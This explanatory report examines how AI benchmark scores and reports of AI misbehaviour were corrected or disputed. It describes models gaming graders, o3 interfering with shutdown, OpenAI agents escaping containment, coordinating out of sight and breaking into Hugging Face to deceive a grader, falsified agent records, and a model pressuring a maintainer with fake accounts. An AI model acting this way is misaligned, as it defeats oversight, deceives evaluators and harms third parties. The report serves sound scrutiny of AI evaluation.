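Developers sometimes correct their own scores for leaked questions. Anthropic revised the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 after a better detector found more leaks on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. The detector flagged 11 solutions in the version of the test that used several agents at once. Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran those questions. Eight of the 11 answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For a single agent, the company marked three flagged solutions wrong without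 rerunning them, which assumes that the agent needed the leaks to solve each one.

### Do leaks change which model comes out ahead?

People often use benchmark scores to choose between models, and a leak that helps every model equally doesn't change their order. Xiao and Cheng compared the rankings of 47 publicly released models on original and reworded questions from four older benchmarks, including GSM8K. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, where 1 would mean an identical order, and no model moved more than three places. The method could have detected larger changes, since when they added deliberately contaminated models to the GSM8K ranking, two of them fell by 10 and 17 places on the reworded questions.

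The largest sign of a leak in any released model was a 16-point gap for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K, and the typical model had no gap. The models were mostly from 2023 and 2024, and the method can't detect training on paraphrases, so we can infer little from the result about the ranking of current models whose developers keep their data secret. Deliberate cheating can change the ranking. In the *CoEval* experiment, the small model that memorised 200 science questions scored 100% on them, while OpenAI's much more capable GPT-4o mini scored 84.5%. On fresh questions, the small model scored 74% and GPT-4o mini scored 81%.

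## What else has made benchmark results wrong?

A model can get a misleading score even on questions that weren't in its training data. The grader may accept work that doesn't solve the task, or the answer key may be wrong. A developer may report a score from a version of the model that nobody else can use, or measure an improvement from a starting score that was too low. Some of these faults make models look better than they are, but wrong answer keys mostly make them look worse.

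### Graders that accept bad work

In February 2025 Sakana AI, a startup backed by the chipmaker Nvidia, announced the AI CUDA Engineer. The system uses language models to write kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on a graphics chip. Sakana reported that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as plain PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

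Programmers outside the company ran the kernels and got very different results. One measured a threefold slowdown, and Lucas Beyer of OpenAI wrote that Sakana's code was subtly wrong, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*. On 22 February Sakana thanked a reader known as main_horse for testing the kernels and helping to show that the system had cheated. The company's statement, preserved in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, describes "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that in a number of cases let the system avoid the check that a kernel's output was correct.

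Sakana's method of searching for kernels made such a flaw especially damaging. The system used evolutionary optimisation: it generated many programs, kept the ones that scored best and produced variants of them. A kernel that skips the calculation finishes almost at once. If the grader doesn't check the output, that kernel looks like the best and the search builds on it, though nobody at Sakana intended this. The newsletter Import AI (2025) called some of the kernels bogus but some of the results impressive. The flaw is a reason to distrust the reported speed-ups, but it doesn't show that the system never wrote a fast kernel.

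Even a correct figure would have been easy to misread. Kowatek describes the claim as a speed-up of up to 100 times in training AI models, but a kernel does only part of that work. If one operation takes a tenth of the training time, making it 100 times faster shortens training by just under 10%.

Similar flaws are common in benchmarks for agents. In April 2026 a team at Berkeley tested eight of them with an agent built to exploit their graders. Buntz (2026) reported in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the agent solved no tasks but scored 100% on six benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests whether an agent can operate a computer. The results do not show that any model on a public leaderboard had exploited the graders.

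However, models sometimes exploit graders during ordinary tests. METR found that OpenAI's o3 did so in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. When METR measures time horizons, it uses language models, keyword searches and people to flag suspicious runs. Several reviewers then examine the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. The whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks.

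A bad grader can also make agents look worse than they are. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* reports an audit of ten popular agent benchmarks against a 43-item checklist. Seven contained shortcuts or impossible tasks, and seven had graders that did not reliably show whether the agent had succeeded. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, relies partly on a language model that treated 45 + 8 as equal to 63. KernelBench, which tests systems like Sakana's, tried too few unusual inputs and so overstated performance by about 31%. OSWorld understated performance on tasks in the Chrome browser by 28% because websites had changed and its grader could no longer read them properly.

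### What a wrong answer key does to a score

Suppose a share e of a benchmark's answers are wrong. A model gives the true answer at a rate p, and on the questions with faulty keys it happens to give the answer that the key wants at a rate q. Then:

observed score = (1 − e)·p + e·q

If 10% of the keys are wrong, a perfect solver never matches the faulty ones, so it scores 90% and loses ten points. A model that can solve 30% of the questions scores 27% if it never matches a faulty key, so it loses only three. The loss is e·(p − q), where e is the share of keys that are wrong, p is the share of questions the model can solve, and q is the share of faulty keys it matches. This loss grows as models improve, whereas the inflation from leaked questions shrinks. Errors in an answer key that hardly mattered when a benchmark was new can therefore hide much of the progress among the best models a year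 later.

The formula also shows when a score is too high. To score 97% on this test, a model would have to match at least 70% of the key's wrong answers. It might do so if the mistakes are common ones, but otherwise it most likely had access to the key.

### Errors in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, the difficult general test on which agents have found leaked answers, has 2,500 questions. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI organised it, and Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe in *Humanity's Last Exam* how they built it from questions that experts submitted. In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, noticed errors in the exam while testing its own agent on it. It then checked the chemistry and biology questions using human experts and AI.

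FutureHouse found that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% (±3.7 percentage points) of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that passed its checks.

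The organisers responded by checking a health-focused subset themselves. Their experts disagreed with 18% of the answers, or 25% under a rule closer to FutureHouse's. Part of the gap between 18% and 29% therefore comes from different rules for how many experts must object before a question counts as wrong. The literature may also be divided on some of the disputed answers. These figures do not apply to the rest of the exam. Mathematics questions, for example, may well have fewer errors.

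FutureHouse blamed the incentives the organisers gave question writers. To make the exam hard, the organisers accepted questions that leading models had failed to answer. But a model will nearly always "fail" a question whose answer key is wrong. If experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong keys, and the models can answer 80% of the other 950, the filter removes 760 good questions and keeps 190, along with nearly all of the 50 bad ones. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21%. Any benchmark that selects questions because models get them wrong therefore needs more checking than an ordinary exam.

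### How FrontierMath got easier when Epoch corrected it

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems, most of which would take a specialist several hours or more to solve. Epoch AI, a research institute that tests AI models, built it with expert mathematicians.

An audit later found errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that the second version, released on 12 June 2026, corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12. If all 147 errors had caused the grader to reject a correct solution, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 58% on the original version. The real maximum score was probably higher, since a model can sometimes guess what a badly worded problem means and give the expected answer.

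Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". All the models scored higher on the new version, but their ranking stayed much the same. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest problems. The old scores were roughly right for comparing models but understated how much mathematics AI could do.

### When the model corrected the physicists

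*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) presents 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics and shows how a strong model can reveal errors in a benchmark's answer key. The researchers asked specialists for problems with answers that were easy to verify but hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers converted symbolic answers to numbers so that the grader would not have to decide whether two differently written formulas were equal.

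Graders at first marked several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong. When they rechecked these with the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the physicists corrected the errors, all of those answers proved right, and Astra's final score was 49 out of 50, or 98%. If four such errors had gone uncorrected, its score would have been 90%.

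The correction mattered most for Astra because no other model solved a problem that Astra had missed. A weaker model would often have failed the miskeyed problems anyway. The researchers also found two problems that did not fully specify which conventions to use, and changed the key to accept each convention the models had chosen.

Comparing a model's answers with the answer key can't reveal a mistake that both contain. Some of the physicists had used AI tools to help solve their own problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Even so, the solutions contained errors that the physicists had missed, and it would have been wrong to assume that the human was right whenever the model disagreed.

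### Two scores for o3

A benchmark score can be correct and still describe performance that users can't get. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, when available models solved less than 2%. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said o3 did this "in aggressive test-time compute settings" (quoted in BusinessGhana), which means OpenAI had let the model do an unusually large amount of computing on each problem.

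OpenAI released o3 the following April. Epoch tested the released model and published its results on 18 April (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). The model scored about 10%.

The two tests differed in several ways. The version OpenAI had tested in December used more computing power than the one it released. The ARC Prize Foundation also found that the public model differed from the early version of o3 it had tested on another benchmark. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts. The problems probably differed too. OpenAI may have used a November 2024 set of 180 problems, while Epoch used a later set of 290.

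The change of problems cannot explain the whole gap. A model that solved a quarter of the 180 problems would have solved 45. If the later set of 290 included all 45, the model would have scored at least 15.5% on it, even if it failed every new problem. Epoch removed ten problems from the private set to publish them, but even if all ten had been among the 45, the minimum would still be 12%. Most of the difference must therefore have come from the model, the compute, the scaffold or chance.

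Some people suspected instead that OpenAI had trained on the benchmark's questions. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of them, and it could see the problems and solutions for all but 50, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. The drop to 10% is poor evidence of such training, because a released model trained on those questions would probably have scored well too. But OpenAI's access is a good reason to want an independent test on the 50 questions it could not see.

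OpenAI had disclosed the extra computing. Chen mentioned it in the same sentence as the score, and an Epoch employee pointed out that the announcements of o3 and its smaller version, o3-mini, each gave two scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. But OpenAI did not say how it had reached the higher score or what that would cost. Nobody could reproduce the result without those details, and anyone who repeated only the higher score was describing a system they could not buy.

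Disputes like this one over developers' scores are unusual. Epoch AI compared developers' reported scores on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, with its own results for the same models. Most matched closely, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation was rare. The GPQA comparison covered one model per developer, from 2023 to 2025, so it can't rule out selective reporting on other tests. Scores on FrontierMath could also differ more, since models could run code and work on a problem for a long time.

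### Improvements measured from too low a start

A claim that training improved a model depends on the scores both before and after training. Suppose a model can solve half the problems in a maths test, but the grader only accepts answers in a particular format and the model uses another one a fifth of the time. It scores 40%. After training, it always uses the right format and scores 55%. Five of the 15 points it gained come from better mathematics, and the other ten come from using the right format.

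Part of Qwen's apparent improvement in the research on random rewards arose this way. Researchers can catch the problem by showing the untrained model an example of the format, or by reading some of its rejected answers. They can also compare their starting score with the developer's published score. If the published score is much higher, the training may only have recovered an ability that the first test missed.

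A weak baseline matters in the same way when researchers compare programs. Sakana measured its speed-ups against plain PyTorch, but comparing them with kernels that engineers had already optimised would have been a harder test.

### How METR's corrections changed its time horizons

METR's time horizons depend on how long people take to do tasks as well as on how often models succeed at them. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. As a result, the best models' horizons were estimated to have doubled every 131 days since 2023, rather than every 165. METR generally revised or removed tasks because their descriptions were confusing, their graders were easy to cheat or their scoring contained errors. But it also added new tasks, so only part of the change corrected mistakes.

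The fitting error that METR fixed in March had inflated recent models' time horizons. A 20% cut amounts to about six weeks of progress at a doubling time of 131 days, and it is small compared with the statistical uncertainty. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She advised against taking the exact number literally.

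While explaining the error, METR described another weakness in its method. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take a person only a few minutes. When METR changed all of the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The estimate fell because, without the failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve dropped more steeply and reached 50% success at a shorter task length.

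Other reasonable choices also move the estimate:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Use only private tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 |
| Adjust for errors in the human times | About 25–40% lower for Opus 4.6 |
| Treat tasks longer than 8 hours as 8-hour tasks | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Count people's failed attempts | 28–47% higher |

METR suspects that Opus 4.6's drop on private tasks shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the result. It traced nearly all the difference to a few RE-Bench tasks on which the model's high scores appeared genuine. The drop could also have meant that the model had trained on the public tasks, but Anthropic told METR that it had not, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation.

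The human times are uncertain because METR measured them for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Errors in these times tend to inflate the strongest models' horizons, since METR has often overestimated the length of the tasks that look longest. But METR also averages only the successful attempts, which probably makes a task look easier than it is if many people gave up on it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included the failed attempts and got the higher horizons in the last row of the table.

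Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

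The trend has held up better than the individual horizons. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis that ErnestScribbler tried, because an error that lengthens every model's horizon by the same proportion does not change the growth rate. The trend could still be wrong if METR hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data. The tasks are also becoming too easy for the strongest models. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), goes on to describe those capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

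## Which reports of AI misbehaviour were walked back?

A report that an AI system misbehaved is harder to check than a benchmark score, which anyone with the data can recalculate, because it concerns a single occasion that most readers cannot inspect. Such a report claims that something happened, that the details are right, that a particular system did it, and that it did so for a particular reason. People have withdrawn or disputed claims of each kind, and news coverage can add further errors. Correcting a detail or the explanation may leave the incident as serious as before, unlike finding that the event never happened.

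### A drone attack that never happened

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference on combat aircraft in London. The society published a summary that quoted him describing a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone had to destroy missile sites, but a human operator made the final decision on each strike. In his account, the drone attacked the operator who kept refusing permission, because training had rewarded it for destroying missiles. After further training taught it not to attack the operator, it attacked the tower that carried the operator's orders.

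Extracts from the summary spread on social media, and some news outlets reported the simulation as fact. On 2 June the Society added a notice that Hamilton had misspoken and that the story was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023). Hamilton said the Air Force had never run the experiment and did not need to in order to see that the outcome was plausible.

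An Air Force spokesperson instead said that people had taken Hamilton's comments out of context, which blames those who repeated them. But Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* quotes the passage from the summary in which he says "We trained the system". Readers had little reason to take that as hypothetical, so his admission that he misspoke is the better explanation.

Full Fact concluded that there was no evidence for the attack, because the original source had withdrawn the claim. That standard is sensible, since Full Fact could not check every simulation that the Air Force or its partners might have run. A denial from the Air Force alone would prove little, since the Air Force had an interest in the matter, but nobody else claimed to have seen the test.

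As a thought experiment, the story is still a reasonable argument about how a badly chosen reward could go wrong. But the person who invented it decided what the drone does, so it isn't evidence of how often a real system would do the same. Later incidents that resemble the story don't make the 2023 report true.

### A wrong speed and a disputed percentage

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code for espionage against about 30 organisations and had broken into a handful of them. The day after publication, the company corrected "thousands of requests per second" to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second".

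If "multiple" means about three, the figure in the first version was roughly a thousand times too high. The correction hardly affects the argument, though, because a human hacker could not sustain several requests per second. The old figure still appears in some places, including a news report copied into the AI Incident Database.

The disputed estimate is that AI did 80–90% of the work. One problem is that Anthropic describes the work in different ways. Its web page gives the figure as a share of "the campaign", while the full report gives it as a share of "tactical" work and puts the human contribution at 10–20% of "total effort". People chose the targets, built the software that directed Claude and approved the main steps. All of this was part of the campaign, but most of it was not tactical work.

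Anthropic based the estimate on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the pattern of activity. It also published the times for two examples. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes. Claude therefore accounted for between 86% and 99% of the working time, which fits the estimate. But Anthropic chose the examples, and measuring by time gives an hour of routine searching far more weight than a minute spent deciding whether to break in. The pace of requests is good evidence that the attackers had automated the work, but it can't show how many of the decisions Claude made, because a script written by a person could also send requests quickly.

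Critics objected most to the lack of technical evidence. Security companies usually publish indicators of compromise, traces such as network addresses that other organisations can search for in their own records. Anthropic published none and did not answer a request for technical information, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). Kevin Beaumont, who had also criticised the ransomware paper, thought the omission suggested that Anthropic did not want others to challenge its account. He may be wrong about the motive, but without the traces outsiders could not confirm the attacks, let alone the percentage.

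Other objections were weaker. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), the security researcher Dan Tentler refused to believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Such a gap would be surprising, but a well-funded team may put far more effort into a tool than an ordinary user does. Ars Technica also asked what use the automation was if so few attacks succeeded. The low success rate is a fair reason to question how dangerous the campaign was, but it doesn't show that less than 90% of the work was automated.

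Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results carefully. This makes the 80–90% figure harder to interpret, because the report does not explain how Anthropic counted the time spent checking, some of which the company may not have been able to see. The figure is best read as Anthropic's own estimate of a quantity it never clearly defined. Nobody has shown it to be wrong, but outsiders do not have the data to confirm it.

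### Invented quotations about a real dispute

In February 2026 Ars Technica retracted an article about an AI agent that had published a blog post criticising Scott Shambaugh by name. Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts, had rejected code that the agent submitted. The article included quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up, and the reporter had not checked them against the original.

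Ars Technica's retraction was a reason to discard the made-up quotations, but not to doubt that the attack happened. The agent's post was public, and Shambaugh had published his own account of the dispute, so readers could confirm the events from those two documents without relying on Ars Technica.

Neither document showed how far a person had directed the agent. Its anonymous operator later came forward and denied telling it to write the post. Outsiders could not verify this denial without complete records of the operator's instructions.

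### Who was writing on Moltbook?

The same uncertainty applied to Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, where AI agents post and people only watch. Within days, screenshots spread of agents that seemed to be discussing their own consciousness, complaining about their owners and planning to talk in private. Many people took the posts as a sign of what AI agents do when left to themselves.

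However, every agent had an owner who could tell it what to write. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people were behind the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. It also found that the site had no way to check whether an account was an AI agent or a person running a script. Some of the most widely shared posts led back to people promoting their own products.

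The posts were real, but readers had often misidentified who was responsible for them. If a person wrote a post, it is not evidence about AI. If an owner asked an agent to write about overthrowing humanity and it did, the post shows that the agent follows instructions. Only a post that the owner did not prompt would support the original interpretation, and even then the agent might be imitating the science fiction and forum arguments in its training data. Readers can't tell these cases apart from a screenshot. They would need the agent's instructions and a log of what it did, which most of the people sharing screenshots did not have.

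### Models that interfered with a shutdown

In other cases people agree on what the AI system did but disagree about why. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, the models saw a notice that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next problem. OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade added an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 still prevented it in 7 of 100.

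Many people took the models' interference with their own shutdown as evidence that they were trying to protect themselves. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suggested a simpler explanation. The models had been told to finish the problems, which a shutdown would prevent, and it was unclear which instruction mattered more. When they told the models they tested that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, the models stopped interfering. A model protecting itself would have had just as much reason to interfere after the clarification as before it.

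Palisade then tested clearer instructions on more models. This reduced the interference but did not eliminate it in every model, so unclear wording can't be the whole explanation. The remaining cases don't establish self-preservation either, because a model strongly rewarded in training for finishing tasks might ignore an order to stop without valuing its own survival.

Palisade did not need to retract its observations, since the models did interfere. The fix depends on why they interfered. If the wording was at fault, a better prompt will fix the problem, but if training has made models too persistent, developers have to change the training.

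### What were OpenAI's agents looking for?

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know whose agent it was and had reported the attack to law enforcement. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face had not attributed the attack to anyone else before then. Neither company has since withdrawn the claim that the breach took place, but there is a dispute over why it happened.

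The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. To pass a task, an agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI first said that the models had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for the test's answers.

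A month later, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded instead that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's grader worked, not to steal the test's answers. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

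The test's creators had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. Within hours, agents had worked out what the hidden data should be, so they had little need for an answer key. But in their messages, the agents assumed that the grader would also check how they had obtained the data and would fail them for cheating. They therefore looked for ways to deceive the grader, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. As far as METR could tell, the grader did not check this, and the agents could have submitted what they had.

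OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, 26 August, kept to the simpler explanation that the agents had tried to cheat by finding the solutions online. In both reports, the agents were cheating, but the reports point to different remedies because keeping test answers off the internet would remove the motive OpenAI describes but not the one METR describes.

METR's explanation is better supported because it accounts for what the agents did after they had the data. However, the investigators had far too much material to read themselves and relied heavily on AI agents that they described as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the records that METR evaluated. OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication, although METR said that, except where noted, the removals were not important to its conclusions. METR took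 no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also acknowledged that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to keep companies willing to invite investigators.

The investigation also found that about 1,200 agents used the message board where the attack took shape, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the attackers were probably no more than a few per cent of the total. Many of the others never found the message board, so their absence from the attack doesn't show that they would have refused to join.

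### Did the people or the models fail?

Several security specialists argued that the Hugging Face incident had more to do with OpenAI's staff than with its models. In Horatau's *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026), a security engineer calls it a failure of security operations rather than a demonstration of what AI can do. OpenAI had isolated the agents from one another but let them share a store of software with network access. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes a specialist who called the company's failure to watch that store more closely "nothing short of negligence".

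In September the political news site Townhall took up the same argument in Bolt's *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026). The headline attributes the claim to a new report, but the article's description states as fact that the incident was human error and "not a rogue AI attack".

There is plenty of evidence of human failure, and the best of it comes from OpenAI's technical report:

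| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Tried to get around limits on internet access and began leaving notes for one another in the software store | The report mentions no response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed some of this activity |
| 26 June–4 July | Took control of the store | After an alert on 27 June, on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
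| 4–6 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Took it offline, cancelled the agents' access and blocked known weaknesses |
| 7 July | | Resumed the hacking tests |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet by a new route and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the breach |
| 19–21 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | Detected the activity, linked it to Hugging Face, stopped the tests and told the public |

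OpenAI accepts that some early signs could have led it to respond sooner. The people in charge of incident response did not know about the message board when they dealt with the failure in early July, even though a colleague had seen agents using one in May.

These failures explain how the agents got out and why nobody stopped them, but not why the agents attacked another company. METR found that agents joined in even though they had identified the attack in their reasoning as outside their assigned tasks. Stronger containment would have kept the agents in, but it would not have changed what they tried to do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes a similar change in the company's view, from understanding the incident mainly as a security problem to concluding that models had resorted to "misaligned strategies" to solve hard tasks,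 meaning strategies that went against what their developers intended.

OpenAI also measured how much the conditions mattered, using a new test built after the incident. Models' tendency to attack the surrounding systems could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. This partly supports both sides. People chose the unusual set-up, which made the behaviour far more common, but the models were capable of it and some were prone to it. Blaming only the staff would also overlook the people who trained the models, whose decisions helped to produce that tendency.

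Some of the disagreement is about the word "rogue". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the word is fair if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it means that the model developed malicious goals. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* objects to the word altogether, because describing software as if it were human hides the responsibility of the people who built it. The Associated Press had advised journalists in September to explain what a system does and who made it. Reporters can follow that advice without choosing a side by reporting that OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test that OpenAI designed and failed to contain.

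The companies also revised smaller parts of their accounts. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, one edit replaced firm language about an answer key with a statement about apparent connections. OpenAI added that agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services, and that its Astra model was not involved. However, according to OpenAI's technical report, one of the models that attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July came from the same family as Astra but had different training in its final stages. Dubach argues that such changes are not signs of failure if the companies date and explain them.

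### Running the incident again

OpenAI also clarified that an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was separate from OpenAI's own incident. In July 2026 the institute was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. The model had internet access during the test, and the safeguards that normally restrict hacking were switched off.

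The model's attack probably can't be explained by it mistaking the maintainer for part of the exercise. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the institute reran the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not make attacks less common. Ignorance of the harm is also an unlikely explanation, because the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful when the institute asked about it separately.

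The replays tested the explanation more directly than interviewing the model or reading its original reasoning could have. Some doubt remains, because a model told that a target is real can treat the statement as part of the test. The institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often but remarked more often that they were being tested. Their better behaviour may therefore come partly from recognising a test and, if so, might not carry over to ordinary use.

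Anthropic's own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", even though the company could have blamed the institute for running the test with the safeguards off. A company's criticism of its own product is more credible than its praise, and the institute had likewise investigated a failure in a test it ran itself. Neither replaces an investigator with no stake in the result, but the two had different interests and both treated the behaviour as a real failure of the model.

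### A report still waiting for confirmation

On 18 September 2026 CNN reported that a chatbot's mistake had brought the United States close to a clash with China. According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific had asked the chatbot to examine the cargo list of a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the war with Iran. This led to a false intelligence report that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Four sources told CNN that the US military then made plans to intercept the ship, as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026).

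The story became more dramatic as others repeated it. The CNN passage quoted by Slashdot describes plans to intercept a ship. In the summary of Campbell's Engadget article, *AI Almost Led The US Military To Start A War With China* (2026), the United States "nearly attacked" the ship, and the headlines of all three articles mention a war. All three rely on CNN, so the four accounts count as one report.

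Four sources are much better than one, particularly if they learned of the episode separately, but the drone story shows that even a senior officer's account can be wrong. Confirmation could come from an official statement, a congressional inquiry or a second news organisation with its own sources. Besides establishing that the event took place, it would need to show whether the chatbot invented the nuclear cargo or offered a guess that the analyst passed on as a finding. Either way, a person had to put the error into an intelligence report and others had to act on it, so a later account could confirm every detail of the episode and still shift much of the blame away from the chatbot.

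## Which checks caught the errors, and how long did correction take?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each corrected a claim within a day of publishing it, while Tesla's film of a self-driving car was still online after more than six years. The table gives the dates for ten cases. It lists the first public doubt and the formal correction separately because the correction lag, the time from publication to correction, includes both the time taken to notice an error and the time taken to act on it.

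| Claim | Published | First public doubt | Correction or withdrawal | Check that worked | Who made the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | 6 Oct 2026 | None known | 7 Oct 2026 (1 day) | Someone found a sign error | Not reported |
| Anthropic's speed figure | 13 Nov 2025 | None known | 14 Nov 2025 (1 day) | Not stated | Not stated |
| First Proof, problem 2 | 14 Feb 2026 | 14–20 Feb 2026 | 20 Feb 2026 (6 days) | Expert reading | The problem setters and other mathematicians |
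| GPT-4 coursework score | 15 June 2023 | 16 June 2023 or soon after | 24 June 2023 (9 days) | Reading the questions, then a rerun | Three MIT students |
| Sakana's fast kernels | Feb 2025 | Feb 2025 | 22 Feb 2025 (3 weeks at most) | Rerun | Outside programmers |
| Drone attack | May 2023 | By 2 June 2023 | 2 June 2023 (under 5 weeks) | The speaker's own admission | Tucker Hamilton |
| Materials paper | Nov 2024 | 2024, about the methods | May 2025 (about 6 months) | Institutional inquiry | MIT, after Charles Elkan's email |
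| Ransomware paper | April 2025 | By Nov 2025 | Taken down, about 7 months later | Expert reading | Security specialists |
| ChatGPT meta-analysis | May 2025 | Soon after publication | 22 April 2026 (about 11 months) | Expert reading, then an editor's inquiry | Ilkka Tuomi, Ben Williamson and Springer Nature |
| Tesla's film | Oct 2016 | 2021 at the latest | None by Jan 2023 | Testimony under oath | The lawyer for a crash victim's family |

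The table has only ten cases, all of them errors that somebody noticed and reported. The dates therefore can't show how often AI claims are wrong or what share of errors a given check finds, but they can rule out some explanations of why certain corrections took so long.

People sometimes raised doubts in private before anyone did in public. Iddo Drori of Boston University posted the GPT-4 coursework preprint, Zhang, Florin and colleagues' *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (2023). Three MIT professors among his co-authors later said in a statement, quoted by Wccftech, that he had posted it "without the consent of many of his co-authors" and after hearing about problems that he should have corrected first. One of them, Armando Solar-Lezama, also said that Drori had wrongly assured him that MIT instructors had given permission to use their course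 materials, according to iSchools' *AI Claim Debunked*. If the professors' account is right, a check had found problems before publication and Drori had ignored it.

### How the lags compare with ordinary publishing
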